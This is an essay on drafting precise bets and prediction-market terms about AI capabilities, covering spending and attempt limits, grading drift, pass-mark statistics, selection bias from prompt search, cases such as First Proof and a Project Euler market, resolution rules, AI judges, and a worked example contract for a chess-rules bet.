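Without a spending limit, people bet partly on how much will be spent, as they did with ARC. Any limit is arbitrary, because a system that fails at $300 may pass at $400, and a limit in dollars allows more computation as prices fall. The limit should suit the task, since a larger budget improves results a great deal on some tests and almost not at all on others.

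Bettors usually can't recover these details from published work. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Ghaderi (2026) found that none of eight well-known papers on agent benchmarks disclosed the cost of running the models or fully specified the testing environment. Ghaderi audited the papers alone and only once, so another reader might score some of them differently.

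A limit on attempts is hard to enforce when people can practise in private. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe announced AI solutions as "a numerator without a denominator", because companies rarely disclose their failed attempts. The parties can avoid this by having a neutral person run the counted attempts on questions nobody has practised on.

The bettors should also decide whether a script may choose between the model's answers and list the tools the model may use, though that list will soon be out of date. Banning web search or code invites the objection that the test covers a product nobody uses. If the bet is about what customers get, it should allow everything the product includes by default. If it is about reasoning, switching tools off makes sense.

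### Marking, new questions and the people involved

When people have to judge the answers, they need a written guide with examples close to the line between pass and fail. Even careful judges' standards drift as they work. Schipper (2026), in *Eight reports, one bar*, marked eight entries in an AI safety contest and found that his own standard had slipped by three quarters of a level. Randomising the order of the answers and hiding who wrote them won't stop this drift, but will keep it from favouring one side.

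A guide can also be so rigid that it fails a good answer nobody expected. In one round of the First Proof mathematics test, a system's solution to one problem differed from the human solution and impressed the referees. The guide should therefore describe what a good answer has to achieve rather than list its required contents.

New test questions keep the answers out of the model's training data. They take work to write and may turn out harder than the bettors had in mind. One solution is to write a single pool of questions and split it at random into a practice set and a test set.

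Somebody also has to run the test. Metaculus warns against questions with no clear way to resolve as no, because they can realistically end only in a yes or a cancellation. The person betting on yes has the stronger reason to try, so the simplest rule is that this person must submit an attempt by a set date or lose. Since this puts the work on one side, the other side could fairly agree to share the cost of the test. Cancelling the bet if nobody tries would be worse, because a yes bettor who expected to fail could avoid losing by doing nothing.

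The parties should choose a judge and a substitute before either of them knows who is winning. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) left the arbiter to be chosen later, though its other terms are careful. The signatories staked a total of $300,000 on whether American output per person will grow by 15% in a year by the end of 2033. The terms name the exact data series, rule out a rebound from a recession, and require waiting for a later official estimate if growth comes out between 14.5% and 15.5%. A single judge's taste can decide a close case, and a panel has its own problems, so the judge should rule only on what the terms don't cover.

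### How often a pass mark gives the wrong result

Suppose a system succeeds on a share p of all suitable questions, and the bet requires k successes on n questions drawn at random. The probability that it passes is

P(pass) = Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), summed over i from k to n.

The table gives this probability for the two pass marks Taelin used and for a longer test.

| True success rate | 10 of 12 | 45 of 50 | 180 of 200 |
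|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 25% | 0.1% | almost 0% |
| 80% | 56% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 85% | 74% | 22% | 3% |
| 90% | 89% | 62% | 56% |
| 95% | 98% | 96% | over 99% |

Requiring 45 correct answers out of 50 is an unreliable test for a 90% success rate. A system with a rate of 85% passes 22% of the time, and one with a rate of exactly 90% fails 38% of the time. More questions make it easier to tell 85% from 90%, but a system right at the pass mark always has roughly even odds of passing.

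It is better for the parties to agree on two success rates, one that clearly deserves a yes and one that clearly deserves a no, and then find a test that separates them. With 40 questions and a pass mark of 33, a system with a true success rate of 90% passes 96% of the time, and one with a rate of 70% passes 6% of the time. A system with a rate of 80% passes 44% of the time, so the parties have to either accept that the result in such a case will depend on luck or add more questions.

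Marking errors can matter as much as luck. If graders wrongly fail one good answer in ten, a system with a true success rate of 90% appears to succeed 81% of the time. Its chance of getting at least 33 of 40 right then falls from 96% to 50%.

### Why the best prompt needs a second test

Trying many prompts and reporting the best score inflates the result. If someone writes 20 prompts, each with a true success rate of 70%, and tests each on its own set of 12 questions, the best score will average about 11 out of 12, and at least one prompt will almost certainly reach 10. The winning prompt is no better than the others and was chosen only because its score was high by luck.

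On a new set of 12 questions, the same prompt has a 25% chance of reaching 10, because luck on the old questions doesn't carry over. On the 40-question test, its chance of passing is 6%. If one of the prompts really is better, it will usually do better on the new questions too, so someone who searches honestly loses little from using new questions.

The same inflation occurs when people choose among models, scaffolds or temperatures, or rerun a test. In a self-reported contest like Taelin's for the cheapest prompt, someone who quietly reran the 12-row test with a prompt that is right 70% of the time would pass after about four tries on average.

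### The Project Euler market

Matthew Barnett, who made the 2022 offer with Besiroglu, used new problems in the Manifold market *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) solve more than 2 of*. It would resolve yes only if OpenAI's next major model solved at least three of the first five Project Euler problems released after the model's launch, so OpenAI couldn't have trained the model on them.

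The market resolves on the "first single public document or comment" that describes a proper attempt. Using the first report rather than the best one stops traders from waiting until somebody gets lucky. But allowing three attempts per problem is generous. If the model solves a problem 30% of the time on a single attempt, it has a 16% chance of solving at least three of five. With three independent attempts at each problem, the chance rises to 78%.

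Barnett defined the next major model as one that OpenAI's staff consistently called GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, one that used more than a certain amount of training compute, or one that over 70% of his Twitter followers considered GPT-4's successor. OpenAI released a model called GPT-4.5 in February 2025, which seems to satisfy the first definition, yet a commenter later discussed GPT-5's results. The commenter noted that GPT-5 had solved about half of the most recent problems in MathArena's tests, but that these problems didn't count because they all predated its launch.

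Somebody therefore had to run a new test, but the terms didn't specify who would do it, by when, or whether the model could run its own programs. The first report could come from a careless tester or from a trader with money on the outcome. Traders put the chance of a yes at 63%.

### First Proof

First Proof's organisers had to solve many of the same problems, and tightened their rules after a loose first round in February 2026. *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (Howlett, 2026) reports that several first-round entries seemed to come from weeklong dialogues that mathematicians had checked, although the rules barred human mathematical help. OpenAI says in *First Proof submissions* that some of its answers were "the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment". The organisers found some proofs nearly impossible to check, according to the Harvard Mathematics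 Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*.

For the second round, the organisers ran the tests themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, set these rules:

- Each system got ten new problems, one shot at each, and 24 hours.
- It could use only models that were open to the public.
- It had to record every token, and First Proof published the code, logs and costs.
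- Two or three expert referees marked each proof without knowing which system had written it.

The referees also had a practical test for how serious a gap was. They considered it minor if they were so confident a competent mathematician could fix it that nobody would need to check the fix. Bettors could adapt this test for legal briefs or computer programs.

For a separate public round, Abouzaid and colleagues asked participants for a complete transcript and a record of the resources they used. A bettor should require the same from anyone who claims to have won with a result produced at home.

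The rules didn't limit tokens, and the total cost ranged from $117 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to $4,799 for a scaffold from the University of California, Los Angeles. A technical fault left ProofCouncil with a blank for the sixth problem, while ChatGPT's answer to that problem came from a separate retry. Anyone betting on which system would do better would have needed a rule for technical faults and retries.

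The headline result, that seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one system, was also easy to misread. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this isn't a 70% score for any single system, and that the second and third rounds shouldn't be pooled because both the problems and the scoring changed.

In the third round, in October 2026, the organisers introduced negative marks to discourage wrong answers. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes a scale from −1 to 1, on which a proof counts as correct at 0.5 or above. If a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, a system with probability p of being right would score 2p − 1 on average by answering and zero by declining, so it should answer only if p is above 50%. Siege, an entry from Anthropic, declined five problems and got three right.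 Declining a problem instead of submitting a wrong proof could change the result of a bet on the total score, but not of a bet on the number of correct proofs.

According to First Proof (2026), ProofCouncil solved nine problems for $1,888, and GPT-6 Astra, queried directly, solved seven for $36. A bet that AI would solve at least eight would have won with no spending limit and lost with a $100 limit. The gap between the two systems is uncertain, because a system with a true success rate of 80% would solve seven or fewer of ten problems 32% of the time and nine or more 38% of the time. *First Proof* (2026), the paper that launched the project, warned that ten questions were too few for a benchmark.

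### When to cancel or split

No list of terms covers every case. Steptoe's *It's Not on the House* describes a market with over $47.3 million in trades on who would "perform" at the Super Bowl. Cardi B appeared briefly in the halftime show, dancing and mouthing lyrics, and nobody had defined "perform".

Metaculus cancels a question as "Ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened, and as "Annulled" if the facts are clear but the question isn't. The dispute over whether Greenblatt's script counted was of the second kind, since everyone agreed on what he had done. Metaculus follows the written text wherever it reasonably can, and compares resolution criteria to a legal contract.

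If a source disappears, Metaculus tries to find an equivalent, unless the question specifies otherwise. Bettors should decide for themselves whether to allow a substitute, because they may care about the fact or about what a particular page reports. a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets* describes traders who correctly predicted the day a government shutdown would end but lost because the official website named in the contract wasn't updated until the next day.

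Manifold leaves most decisions to the person who created the market. If that person is absent and the terms are unclear, three moderators must all agree, or the market is cancelled. If each independently had an 80% chance of preferring the same reading, they would all agree only 52% of the time. Moderators also let a creator's doubtful ruling stand if it is at all defensible, so traders are betting on the creator's judgement as well as the event.

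On Polymarket, anyone can challenge a proposed result by putting up a bond, typically $750. After a second challenge, holders of the cryptocurrency UMA vote on the result. This gives traders a way to appeal, but some voters may have bet on the market themselves.

Cancelling a bet returns everyone's stake, but it takes away the profit of people who forecast well and gives whoever is losing a reason to claim that the terms are unclear. Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* argues for settling at a percentage when a condition is half met. The ARC market showed that this helps only if the terms include a formula, such as the share of judges who vote yes. Two people with a private bet should probably cancel only if something outside their control prevents the test, and otherwise let the judge choose a winner.

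### AI judges

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford University, proposes in the a16z crypto article that a language model should decide disputed markets. The market's creator would lock in the exact model version, prompt and information sources when the market opened, so traders could study the model before they bet. The model would have no money at stake, and nobody could bribe it. Hall admits that it would make mistakes, but argues that it only has to be predictable, because traders can take its tendencies into account. He and the publisher have an interest in the idea, since he advises blockchain companies and a16z invests in them.

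The proposal suits questions about news events better than questions about what AI can do. A judge locked in today may be much weaker than the model it has to grade in three years, and might pass a subtle mistake or reject a proof it can't follow. A company may also shut down the judging model before the deadline, though the parties can avoid this by storing an open model. Because of sampling, the same judge can rule differently on the same answer, so the terms should fix the temperature or take a majority of several runs. The text being judged could also contain instructions aimed at the judge.

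AI judges are more useful for narrow checks. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* used a second language model to compare its system's results with First Proof's published answers, and describes the grades as comparisons of statements, not reviews of proofs. A bettor could similarly use an AI judge to screen clear cases and leave the close ones to people.

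### A vague bet rewritten

Suppose Maya bets Joel $500 that by spring 2027 an AI will give "a reasonable response" when asked how a change to the rules of chess would affect play. They could turn this into the following contract.

| Term | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Claim | Maya can find one prompt with which the model passes at least 33 of 40 new questions |
| Model | One model on public sale on 1 March 2027, which Maya names that day, at its highest reasoning effort. If the company withdraws it, she names another within a week and keeps her prompt |
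| Prompt | At most 1,000 words, the same for every question, with examples allowed. Maya posts its hash by 31 March |
| Search | At most 10 hours and $200, using 20 practice questions |
| Attempts | One answer per question. Only a lost connection allows a rerun |
| Tools | No web search, code or scaffold |
| Budget | $1 per question |
| Questions | A chess teacher writes 65 rule changes. A random draw assigns 20 to practice, 40 to the test and 5 as spares for faulty questions |
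| Pass | The answer makes a specific claim about play, gives a correct reason and contains no false statement about the rules |
| Graders | Three strong club players, by majority. They also mark 20 answers by other players and don't know who wrote which |
| Who runs it | Ines, a friend of both, in April. If Maya posts no prompt, Joel wins |
| Judge | Ines rules on anything not covered here, with Paul as her substitute |
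| Cancellation | The bet is off if neither Ines nor Paul can run the test by 31 May, or if fewer than 12 of the 20 human answers pass |

The last condition guards against graders who are too harsh. If they reject most answers from competent players, they are applying a stricter standard than "reasonable".

Terms this detailed take a lot of work. At five minutes per question and two minutes per answer, the teacher and graders would spend about 11 hours on a $500 bet. One objection in the online discussion *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* is that long criteria make questions slower to write and harder to understand. According to *Question Writing*, Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve. For a $20 bet, Maya and Joel could keep just the claim, the model, the number of attempts, the judge and the rule for what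 happens if nobody tries.

Suppose first that Maya tests 15 prompts and the best one gets 19 of 20 practice questions right. In the real test, 31 answers pass. She then reruns two of the failed questions with web search on and gets good answers to both. Joel still wins, because the contract allows one answer and no tools. The drop from 95% to 78% isn't surprising, since the practice score was the best of 15. Joel would be wrong to conclude that the model can't do the task, because even a model with a true rate of 80% would miss the pass mark 56% of the time.

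Now suppose the company withdraws Maya's model in early April. She names a replacement within the week and keeps the same prompt. During the test, the connection fails partway through one answer, so Ines runs it again. One rule change makes the game unplayable, so she uses a spare question. This time 34 answers pass, six of them by two votes to one. Joel complains that only 28 convinced all three graders, but the contract requires only a majority. The graders also passed 14 of the 20 human answers, which is enough to show they weren't too harsh, so the result stands and Joel owes Maya $500.
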